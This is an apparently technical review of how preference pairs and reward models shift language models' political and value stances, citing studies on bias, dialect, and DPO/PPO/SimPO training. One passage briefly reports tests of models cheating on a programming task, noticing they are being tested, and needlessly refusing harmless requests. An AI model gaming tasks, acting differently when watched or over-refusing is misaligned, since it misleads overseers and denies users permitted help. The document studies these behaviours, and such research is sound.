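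The penalty for spiritual reflections could have the same effect on answers about religious dress. A good answer against bans explains why a headscarf matters to the woman who wears it, while an answer for bans can discuss only uniforms and customers. A reward model that has learned to score spiritual content lower might therefore favour answers for bans, even if every labeller opposed them. This is speculation, but developers could easily test it by adding and removing spiritual passages and comparing the scores.

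One experiment shows that preference pairs can teach a reward model whether to favour refusals. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters often chose an answer that met a toxic request over one that refused it. A reward model trained on these votes, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and retrained from the same starting model. The score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. A developer who mixes HH-RLHF with LMArena therefore trains the reward model on contradictory preferences about requests such as the one for jokes about women in headscarves.

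In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked directly for values in HH-RLHF. Five researchers sorted 6,501 of its examples into seven categories, including information seeking, civility and tolerance, and justice and rights. The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. The categories appeared in almost identical proportions in the chosen and rejected answers. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of chosen answers and 33.71% of rejected ones, and justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of each.

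This result is weak evidence that the dataset has no value gap, because the method could hardly have found one. The categories mostly describe what the user wants, and both answers in a pair share a prompt, so they will usually fall into the same category. Answers on opposite sides of a question about religious dress, for example, would probably both count as justice and rights. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of the prompt and answer together, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the replies that differ.

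The audit is more useful as a measure of coverage. Justice and rights made up the smallest category in all three datasets that Obi and colleagues examined, and only 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. A reward model therefore has few examples to learn from on these subjects, so whatever the base model already contains can have more influence. Some of the labels are also poor. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply suggests changing the definition of a woman, though the labeller may just have thought the other reply was worse.

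Neither audit covers UltraFeedback, despite its influence on open models. The evidence about this dataset is indirect and comes from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. They scored the statements with UltraRM and two smaller reward models that other groups had trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest for UltraRM, the largest of the three, but the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

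The more surprising experiment used no human preferences. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, starting from base Pythia models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used four sets of facts:

- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers
- FEVER, which contains claims about people, places and other entities from Wikipedia
- SciQ, which covers science
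- 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model then scored the left-leaning political statements higher.

Political content in the facts can't explain much of this. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets, and the researchers removed it before training. They also checked whether superficial wording was responsible, as it might be if "not" appeared more often in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model that used only three-word sequences reproduced the lean on the AI-written facts but showed no clear match on the other three sets.

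The lean varied by topic. The next table shows the overall effect plus each topic's adjustment from the regression. A negative number means the left-leaning statement scored higher.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

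The two columns use different scales, so only their signs are comparable. The estimates for the ordinary models are rough, with standard errors of about 0.2 on the topic adjustments. Still, a gap of 0.54 would matter in training, since a smaller gap of 0.405 moved an evenly split model to 98% in the earlier example.

A lean like this isn't always an error. Partisan statements often contain factual claims, and on climate change the more accurate statement should score higher. That argument is much weaker for LGBTQ+ rights, where the disagreement is largely about values. Fulay and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have written one side's statements more convincingly.

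The fact-trained models' left lean can't come from preference labellers, because those models weren't trained on their labels. It could come from pretraining or from something in the fact datasets that the checks missed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that a model may learn in pretraining how politicised some topics are. All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same text, so a different base model might lean left less, or lean right.

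Santurkar and colleagues found that base models tend to express more right-leaning opinions than fine-tuned ones, which seems to count against pretraining as the source of the left lean. But pretraining could still be the source, because a base model may often continue a text with conservative opinions yet associate the tone of factual writing with left-leaning statements. Training it to reward facts would draw on that association.

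We can't tell from these results which answer on religious dress would score highest. The topic isn't in the regression, and it doesn't fit a left-right scale well, since an American conservative may defend religious freedom at work while a French one supports a ban on headscarves. The test also had no balanced statements, so a reward model could score Against above For and still score Balanced highest.

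### Survey groups and stereotypes

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with survey respondents, mainly using 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Elle had each reward model score every answer option, then converted the scores into percentages using exponentials, as Bradley-Terry does. The alignment between a model and a group is 1 if their percentages match exactly and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

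How closely a model matched people in general depended mostly on which model it was. In a similar comparison with PRISM participants, the best model scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. But the order in which groups ranked by closeness was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. People from the American South and people with less formal education ranked closest, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked much lower.

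This seems to contradict the left-leaning scores that Fulay and colleagues found. Different models can't fully explain this, because both studies include UltraRM and an OpenAssistant DeBERTa model. But the studies measure different things. Fulay and colleagues compared the scores of two opposed statements, while Elle measured how closely a model's spread of answers resembles a group's, over questions that include science and personal relationships as well as politics.

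A reward model's spread of answers also depends on the scale of its scores. Suppose a model scores For 0.2 higher than Against on a yes-or-no question about dress bans. Elle's conversion turns this into 55% For and 45% Against. The model's alignment is then 0.95 with a group that splits 60–40 in favour of bans and 0.65 with a group that splits 90–10. If all its scores were ten times larger, the conversion would give 88% For, and the alignments would be 0.72 and 0.98, making the second group the closer one. Both versions score For higher, and a developer who also multiplied β by ten would get the same trained model.

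A reward model with closely spaced scores will therefore look most like groups whose answers are evenly spread, whichever side it scores higher. That might explain why people with less formal education came out closest, if their answers to these surveys are more spread out. The comparison of opposed statements better shows developers which way training will push a model.

Elle also tested the models for stereotypes. In one question from the BBQ benchmark, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to score three answers about who planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown" unless an added sentence reports that the Christian man confessed. UltraRM, Starling and LLM-Blender mostly scored the right answer highest. Two other models tended to favour the stereotyped answer, and two more leaned towards "unknown", which is wrong when the text gives the answer.

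UltraRM did much worse on StereoSet. One item begins "He is an Arab from the Middle East" and offers a continuation that calls him a pacifist, one that calls him a probable terrorist, and an irrelevant one about a dog that wants a walk. UltraRM tended to score the stereotyped continuation highest for every demographic group tested. This is compatible with its BBQ result, because a capable model can work out the correct answer to a BBQ question. StereoSet items have no correct answer, and a stereotype is often the more familiar continuation. Several weaker models showed no such preference, but they scored the irrelevant sentence about as highly as the others, so they may not have understood the text.

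These tests can't show whether UltraRM learned its stereotypes from UltraFeedback, because Elle didn't compare it with a model trained from the same base on other pairs. The tests are also getting old, since all seven models date from about 2023 and Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. More recently, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models, including the state of the art. They still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, and newer ones related to the order of the answers and the style of particular language models. Better reward models are therefore unlikely to have lost their social biases without deliberate correction, but Elle's tests would need to be repeated on newer models to check.

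### Dialect and named identity

A reward model can also treat people differently because of how they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL) and on what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 prompts with known chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and used rule-based software to translate them into AAL. Every model was less accurate on the translated versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

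Some of the errors would matter to users. For a mainstream English prompt requesting a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored the refusal higher. When the same prompt left out "is", as AAL grammar allows, the model gave the higher score to an answer that revealed the PIN. For a question about putting down a sick dog, another model scored a sympathetic reply higher when the question was in mainstream English, but a refusal higher when it was in AAL.

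All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions of answers above the AAL versions, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did this even when the prompt was in AAL, so training on their scores would push a chatbot to reply in mainstream English. It is less clear whether that harms AAL speakers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

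The translation software may account for part of the gap. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the naturalness of some of its translations at only about 3 out of 5, so a reward model could be penalising awkward text instead of the dialect. On 2,365 texts that people had written in both varieties, six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred AAL, and two showed no clear preference. But those texts were mostly tweets, which the models had to score without a prompt, so this comparison isn't fully reliable either.

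Mire and colleagues show that AAL is scarce in preference datasets and suggest that this partly explains the lower accuracy. AAL is probably scarce in pretraining data too, and the study wasn't designed to separate the two effects. The scores of its DPO-trained models measure only changes from the reference model, so they exclude any preference the reference model already had. The three models with "DPO" in their names still favoured mainstream English in the translated pairs, by 0.48 to 0.62 standard deviations, which suggests that preference training added to the gap, but the same three favoured AAL on the human-written texts.

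Users can also state their identity. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of adding a short opening phrase that names a group to a prompt. A user might begin the religious-dress question with "I am a Muslim woman" or "I am a white man". A good answer might reasonably change its examples to suit the user, but the user's identity shouldn't decide whether For beats Against. They found that these phrases shifted reward models' preferences across several open datasets, regardless of the type of model.

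Elle also tried adding demographic descriptions to prompts, but in most cases this didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of the group named. This again measures something different from which answer wins, because a prefix can change the winning answer without making the model more representative of the people it mentions.

Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding modified examples to the training data. This shows that preference pairs can weaken the bias, but not that they caused it. Even if the base model already associates "Muslim" with particular opinions, training on pairs where the prefix doesn't affect which response wins could teach the reward model to ignore the prefix.

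### What the base model brings

*Toward Large Language Models that Benefit for All* notes that bias in a chatbot's output can come from pretraining, the reward model or the reinforcement learning that follows, and argues for testing each separately. The cleanest test of the reward model is to train four versions, one for each combination of two base models and two sets of preference pairs. Suppose For's score minus Against's comes out as follows.

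| | Pairs from dataset 1 | Pairs from dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Base model B | +0.5 | 0.0 |

In this invented case, changing the preference pairs moves the gap by 0.5 and changing the base model moves it by 0.1, so most of the difference comes from the labels. If the gap varied mainly between base models, new labels would be a poor remedy, and the developer would do better to start from another model.

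The closest anyone has come to this test is a 2025 study by Brian Christian and colleagues, which used single words. They had ten open reward models score every word or part of a word in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models with similar purposes ranked the words quite differently. Some gave low scores to words for particular identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. If most of the pairs that mention a group come from hostile prompts, the group's name will often appear in rejected answers, and the reward model may learn to penalize the name as well as the hostility. Movva and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well results from one-word answers apply to ordinary conversations.

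In a follow-up published in early 2026, Christian and colleagues traced some of these differences to pretraining. Reward models built on Llama favoured words associated with agency, meaning competence and the pursuit of goals, while those built on Gemma favoured words associated with communion, meaning warmth and ties to other people. The difference remained when they trained both kinds on the same pairs in the same way, and when they varied the source and amount of preference data. It was already visible in the word probabilities of the underlying language models.

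It is easy to imagine a link between agency or communion and views on religious dress, though neither is itself a position on the issue. An answer about an employer's freedom to run a business uses the vocabulary of agency, and one about a worker's ties to her faith and community uses the vocabulary of communion. Two developers could then buy the same labels, start from different base models, and get reward models that disagree about which answer is better.

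## How far preference pairs move a model's stance

Ordinary preference pairs tend to move a model's stance less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, but pairs whose answers take opposite sides can make a mostly neutral model argue for one of them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured both effects by testing models repeatedly during training. They conclude that SFT largely settles a model's stances and that later preference training rarely changes them. Their tables, some of which they have since revised, support the first conclusion better than the second.

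### Measuring a stance

Bhatia and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o turn them into questions, and sorted the questions by subject. They kept 11 subjects on which people's values differ and picked 50 questions at random from each, for a total of 550. The subjects are abortion, immigration, the death penalty, climate change, racism, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, religion, family, work, elections, and economic and social policy.

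Each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, generated five answers to every question. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers used the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to the three labels, so a mildly supportive answer might count as 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral. They averaged these probabilities over all the answers on a topic and subtracted the earlier checkpoint's average from the later one's. If the neutral average rises from 0.20 to 0.58, the shift is 38 points, or roughly 38 more neutral answers in every 100.

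The test therefore measures free-form answers rather than questionnaire choices. GPT-4o's labels seem dependable. The researchers checked 100 by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label for 93% of 25,000 answers. But "neutral" includes answers that take no stance, so Balanced and Refusal both count as neutral. GPT-4o also judged the stance towards the topic rather than the question. If the test had included the religious-dress question under religion, GPT-4o might have labelled an Against answer as support, because that answer defends religious practice. With only 50 questions per topic, shifts of a few points could be noise.

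### What the model learns before it sees a pair

The researchers fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). They trained one version of each on real conversations from WildChat and another on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and answers mostly written by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

WildChat made the models more neutral. On abortion, the smaller Llama model's neutral share rose by 73 points, while support fell by 30 and opposition by 43. Its neutral share rose by 46 points on religion and 38 on immigration, but by only 14 on racism. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share on immigration but raised support by 15 points. Most of these shifts were nearly complete by the first checkpoint, about 9% of the way through training, so they may have happened sooner.

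The models mostly reflected the stances in their training data. GPT-4o classified 63% of the WildChat conversations that resembled the test questions as neutral, and 62% of those in Alpaca as supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that synthetic data like Alpaca is too agreeable, but agreeableness alone doesn't explain why, in all four models, Alpaca raised support for abortion by 14 to 16 points and lowered support for the death penalty by 3 to 8 points. A left-leaning slant in the data would account for both changes, though the falls in support for the death penalty are small.

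Preference labels may have contributed to SFT's large effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers and which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. A model that imitates those answers can pick up habits that GPT-3.5 learned from OpenAI's preference pairs. If an OpenAI labeller preferred a Balanced answer to a For answer, that choice could affect a Llama model whose developers collected no preference pairs.

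Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in its own commercial models in 2026. Its interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pretraining only, gave them Gemini's usual SFT, and compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other stages. The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- choices in ethical dilemmas, and whether the model noticed that it was in a test
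- refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones
- cheating on a programming task
- problem behaviours in replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts

The SFT-only models scored much like the released models on every test. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming that the result will hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. None of the tests measured political stance. The closest was the test for needless refusals, which is relevant to whether a model would answer the religious-dress question at all. The team doesn't say in its short post who or what wrote the SFT answers, so preferences could have entered Gemini indirectly through those answers too.

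Some of a model's leaning may come from an even earlier stage of training. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of OLMo 2, which its developers publish in full. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the neutral documents had nothing to do with politics.

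| Stage | Documents checked | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Late pretraining, on higher-quality text | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| SFT | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| DPO | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage, by about 3 to 1 in pretraining, 12 to 1 in SFT and 6 to 1 in DPO. The classifier makes a fair number of mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 71% on human-labelled news articles. But random mistakes are unlikely to produce a gap this wide at every stage.

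Ceron and colleagues then tested the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. The dominant stance in the training data correlated strongly with the models' stance (r = 0.90). If each issue is one data point, though, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.53 to 0.98. The method also uses statements from voting-advice websites, written for people to agree or disagree with, so it is more like a questionnaire than Bhatia and colleagues' test is. The correlation also can't show that the training documents caused the models' stance.

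The 6-to-1 ratio in the DPO data is even harder to interpret, because left-leaning text pushes the model left only when it appears in the chosen answer.

### Ordinary preference pairs

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on UltraFeedback, using PPO, DPO and SimPO in separate runs. They describe the resulting change in stance as minimal or absent, and report similar results for HH-RLHF. That description is fair for abortion but understates the change for the other two topics in their main table. The figures below appear to come from the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, and show the change in points.

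| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate change | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |

A 27-point rise in support for climate action isn't negligible. SFT on WildChat had raised the same model's neutral share on climate change by 25 points, and SimPO then reversed 24 points of that increase. On abortion, SimPO reversed only 10 points of SFT's 73-point change.

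All three methods also made the model less neutral on all three topics. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the shift away from neutrality was toward support, while with DPO, much or nearly all of it was toward opposition. So preference pairs may gradually turn some Balanced answers into For or Against ones, even if nobody designed the pairs to teach a stance.

The researchers attribute the generally small shifts to a small value gap, which is the difference in stance between the two answers in a preference pair. To measure it, they found pairs that resembled their test questions, had GPT-4o estimate the probabilities of support, neutral and oppose for each answer, and calculated the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. Two Balanced answers are at a distance of 0, while a For answer is at the maximum distance, √2 (about 1.41), from either an Against or a Balanced answer.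 In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs were close to 0, as the two answers usually differed in style or tone rather than stance.

This measure records how far apart the two answers are but not which one was chosen. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of For and Against answers, with each side chosen in 500. Every pair is at the maximum distance, but the labels favor neither side overall. Now suppose in 1,000 other pairs, GPT-4o gives the chosen answer a 55% chance of being supportive and the rejected one 50%, with the difference coming out of neutral. The distance is only 0.07, but every label favors the more supportive answer. A small, consistent tilt like this could explain why ordinary pairs made the model less neutral on all three topics, though Bhatia and colleagues don't test it.

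### Pairs of opposing answers

To test their explanation, the researchers made a dataset with a large value gap. They picked 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that covered the 11 topics. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, answered each prompt twice, once as a strong supporter of a position and once as a strong opponent. The researchers always labeled the supportive answer as chosen in one set of runs and swapped the labels in the other.

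This is a good design because the texts stay the same and only the labels change. If Qwen wrote more persuasively for one side, that advantage would help the training in one set of runs and hinder it in the other. When the two sets of runs push a model in opposite directions, the labels must be the cause.

DPO moved the smaller Llama model's stance toward the chosen answers. Its support for abortion rose by 84 points when the supportive answers were chosen, and its opposition rose by 90 when the opposing answers were chosen. On economic and social policy, the shifts were 77 and 63 points. These shifts fit Pan and colleagues' formula, in which a stance becomes more common if it appears more often among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones.

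The changes in the model's answers were in line with the numbers. Before preference training, the model responded to a question about making abortion completely legal and free by saying it had no opinions, then set out both sides. After PPO on the supportive pairs, it did much the same. After DPO, it said it supported access to abortion and left out the other side. After SimPO, it still said it had no opinions but went on to argue mainly for abortion rights, a change that would be missed by checking only for the disclaimer.

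According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours but moves the model only partway towards one it doesn't. In their example, immigration, training on supportive pairs raised support by 53 points, while training on opposing pairs raised opposition by 46 points and lowered support by 6. The paper's text mislabels the 46-point rise as support, but the full results show that it was in opposition.

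The abortion result doesn't fit their description. Opposition rose by 90 points, so the model must have opposed abortion in at most 10% of its answers beforehand, which means DPO made a rare stance dominant. Their explanation is that DPO's training signal is strongest when the model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. This is doubtful, because DPO starts by giving every pair the same weight. The pull of the reference model better explains why the starting stance matters. Every label in a run favoured the same side, so nothing in the data would make the model stop halfway. Where it did, training may have ended too soon, or its effect may not have fully generalised to the test questions.

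The results from the other two methods are hard to reconcile with the value-gap explanation. The next table shows the change in the smaller Llama model's support, in points, after training on UltraFeedback and after training on the synthetic pairs in which the preferred response expressed support.

| Method | Pairs | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | UltraFeedback | +5 | +11 | +20 |
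| PPO | Synthetic | −1 | 0 | +5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | +7 | +2 | +1 |
| DPO | Synthetic | +84 | +53 | +44 |
| SimPO | UltraFeedback | +11 | +18 | +27 |
| SimPO | Synthetic | +43 | +15 | +24 |

With PPO, the synthetic pairs moved the model less than the UltraFeedback pairs did. With SimPO, they moved it much further on abortion but slightly less on the other two topics. If a small value gap were the main obstacle, the synthetic pairs should have moved the model further with every method. One likely reason they didn't is the amount of training. The researchers used about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, more than six times as many as in the synthetic set, and went through each set three times. A method that takes small steps would have had far more time to move the model on UltraFeedback.

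Bhatia and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, 20 times higher for DPO (0.00001) than for PPO and SimPO (0.0000005). They took these settings from earlier work on each method, which is sensible if the aim is to see what developers would get in practice. But they report no runs in which the three methods had the same learning rate, so we can't tell from their experiment whether DPO moves stances further because of its loss function or because of its larger steps. They suspected that SimPO's fixed margin, γ, was limiting how far it moved stances, but changing γ made little difference.

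### The starting model matters as much as the method

Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves what a model learned in SFT, and they attribute this to the KL penalty. Their claim that PPO preserves SFT learning is true of the models they trained on WildChat, but wrong for the Alpaca versions in one of the two conditions. The table below shows the average change, in points, for the stance that the pairs favoured, across all 11 topics for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

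| SFT data | Stance that won | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

(The revised paper prints exactly the same shifts for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen, which can't be right for both. An earlier version gives these figures for Qwen.)

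When the Qwen model had been trained on Alpaca and the preference pairs favored opposing answers, PPO moved its stance further than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. Opposition rose by 54 points on economic and social policy and by 50 on religion. PPO hardly moved the version trained on WildChat, but the KL penalty and learning rate were the same for both versions, so neither can fully explain the weak effect.

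A likelier explanation is that PPO can reinforce only the answers that the model writes during training. A model trained on WildChat gives mostly neutral answers on many of these topics, so the reward model seldom scores an Against answer that PPO could reinforce. A model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often, so PPO has more answers with a stance to reinforce. DPO doesn't depend on what the model writes, because each preference pair already contains both answers. Bhatia and colleagues don't test this explanation, but a developer could by counting how often each stance appears in the answers that PPO samples.

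The effects in the third row are probably small because training on Alpaca had already made the model supportive, which left less room for an increase.

With PPO, pairs in which the Against answer is preferred to the For answer may hardly change a model that usually gives Balanced answers on religious dress, but may greatly shift the stance of one that usually picks a side. A developer therefore has to test a set of pairs on the model in question to find out what it will do.

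### Leaving one stance without adopting another

These experiments swapped the chosen and rejected stances rather than changing one at a time, so they can't show whether a model learns more from the chosen answer or the rejected one. But some results suggest that pushing a model away from a stance is easier than making it adopt the opposite one.

In the WildChat version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO on pairs that favoured opposition to climate action cut support by 37 points, but opposition rose by only 8. Neutral answers rose by about 28. SimPO had a similar effect on gender and LGBTQ+ rights. Support fell by 23 points, neutral answers rose by 23, and opposition didn't change, so measuring only the chosen stance would miss SimPO's effect.

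This doesn't always happen. The same DPO condition raised the smaller Llama model's opposition to climate action by 57 points. Still, when a developer trains a model to prefer Against to For, some For answers may turn into Balanced answers or refusals instead of Against ones. The test doesn't distinguish Balanced answers from refusals.

### Results to treat with caution

A smaller β is usually understood to let a DPO model move further from the reference model, but Bhatia and colleagues write that it kept their models closer. This also conflicts with their account of PPO, where a smaller KL penalty allowed larger shifts. DPO's formula multiplies each step by β, so a small β could in principle slow down a very short run, but the optimisers developers normally use rescale the steps and largely cancel that effect. The claim is probably a mistake, so it is a poor guide to choosing β.

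On some topics, the training pairs addressed a different question from the test. For family values, the "oppose" answers defended traditional families and criticised other kinds of relationship. GPT-4o then judged the trained model's stance towards "family and relationship values". Someone who defends traditional families would probably say they support those values, which may be why DPO on the "oppose" pairs raised the WildChat-trained Qwen model's measured support by 21 points.

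Oddly, DPO raised measured support for racism whichever answers the pairs favoured. The increase was 9 points when they favoured the "support" answers, which Qwen2.5 had been told to write as a strong supporter of racism, and 17 points when the pairs were reversed. GPT-4o may have counted agreement that racism is a serious problem as support. Whatever the reason, these figures don't show how easily preference pairs can make a model more or less racist.

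A broader limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that someone who opposes immigration because of wages gets the same label as someone who opposes it because of culture, though their values differ. Similarly, an employer who would ban all religious symbols and one who dislikes only headscarves would both count as For on religious dress, yet a model trained on the second employer's arguments would have learned something much worse. The researchers' full preference-training results also cover only the two smaller models.

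### Training a model towards a political side

In 2024, before *Value Drifts*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used preference pairs in *PoliTune* to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model lean right or left. They began with posts from Truth Social, whose users are mostly conservative, and from Democratic-leaning groups on Reddit. A larger Llama model discarded weak or irrelevant posts. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction, an answer that fitted the target ideology and an answer that contradicted it. This produced 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones.

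Agiza and colleagues used DPO with a β of 0.1 and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, so they needed only a single graphics card. To measure the change, they had GPT-4 score the models' free-form answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). They also gave the models the Political Compass test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale and a social one. Both measures moved in the intended direction, so the change wasn't confined to the questionnaire.

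However, the free-form test had only five prompts, two of them identical as printed, and all asked outright for political opinions, such as what the model thought of Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders. A model could learn to call itself conservative without changing how it answers a shop owner's question about headscarves. Bhatia and colleagues' 550 questions are a much better test of whether such answers change.

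The PoliTune pairs also taught more than ideology. One right-leaning example uses a question about how to make sure sources are credible. The chosen answer recommends institutions that share the writer's values, along with Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends comparing several reputable outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on this pair encourages a conservative outlook and also discourages checking sources. A developer who wanted to change only the stance would need chosen answers that are just as conservative but recommend careful checking.

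### Giving each party its own voice

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) wanted one model that could state each Swiss party's position accurately when asked. Their data consisted of about 100,000 comments that parliamentary candidates wrote on smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates, to explain their views on some 200 political questions.

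Each prompt named a party, a language and an issue. The chosen answer was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected answer was a comment by a candidate from another party on the same issue and in the same language. The same comment could therefore be chosen when the prompt named one party and rejected when it named another. Such pairs have a large value gap, but they train the model to follow the party label instead of always taking one side.

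The researchers used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which needs no reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one step:

ORPO loss = SFT loss on the chosen answer − λ × log σ(log(odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)))

The odds of an answer are p / (1 − p), where p is its average probability per token, and λ is the weight on the comparison between the two answers' odds. If p is 0.5 for the chosen comment and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the comparison adds 0.51 × λ to the loss. If p for the rejected comment falls to 0.2, the comparison adds only 0.22 × λ. ORPO's SFT term gives some protection against likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answer's probability that Razin and colleagues found in DPO.

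Stammbach and colleagues measured only free-form answers. When they asked ChatGPT to speak for different parties about equal opportunities in education, it gave nearly the same progressive answer each time, even for the right-wing SVP. Their trained model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, gave different answers for different parties. The wording of those answers overlapped by 0.24 on average, about half as much as ChatGPT's. On MAUVE, which measures how closely a model's texts resemble human ones, the trained model scored 0.64. The same model trained with SFT alone scored 0.38, and ChatGPT scored 0.24, or 0.49 when the prompt included examples.

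These two measures partly depend on style, so a model that wrote like the candidates could score well on both even if it got the party's position wrong. Candidates often write short, blunt comments, and so did the trained model. For the liberal FDP, it answered only that the cantons are responsible for providing schools.

The human ratings, which are more informative, favored the ORPO model's answers in about 60% of comparisons. The model won 60% of the comparisons that raters decided mainly on accuracy, but only 44% of those they decided on nuance. Training on the pairs seems to have taught the model what each party thinks, but also made it explain those positions less fully.

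The team also tried DPO and RLHF but found the output unsatisfactory. They didn't tune either method, and they expect both could be made to work, so this is little evidence that ORPO is better for political questions. All of their prompts named a party, so the experiment doesn't show which party's answer, if any, the model would give to a user who simply asks whether employers should be allowed to ban religious dress.

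## Training models to give balanced answers

The published rules of both OpenAI and Anthropic favour a balanced answer when a user asks whether employers should be allowed to ban religious dress, without naming a party or requesting one side. Preference pairs can in principle teach a model to give such an answer, but the result depends on which answers the developer rejects and on what counts as balanced. Tests that define balance differently have ranked the same families of chatbots in opposite orders.

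### Which answers to reject

The obvious pair has Balanced as the chosen answer and For as the rejected one. The model from the earlier example of likelihood displacement gives Balanced 40% of the time and For 30%. If a developer runs DPO on this model with only such pairs, at β = 0.1, and stops when the margin reaches 0.4, the odds of Balanced against For grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, from 4:3 to about 73:1.

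The loss on these pairs depends on nothing else. If we treat each kind of answer as a single text, these two finished models have exactly the same loss:

| Answer | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40% | 69% | 15% |
| For | 30% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Against | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Refusal | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Model A has learned to give Balanced answers instead of For answers, while Model B has learned only to avoid For answers and mostly gives Against answers. Likelihood displacement can produce a model like B.

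Adding pairs that reject Against and Refusal also determines the other odds. If all three margins reach 0.4, only one set of probabilities is possible for the four answers, with Balanced at 97% and the other three sharing the remaining 3%.

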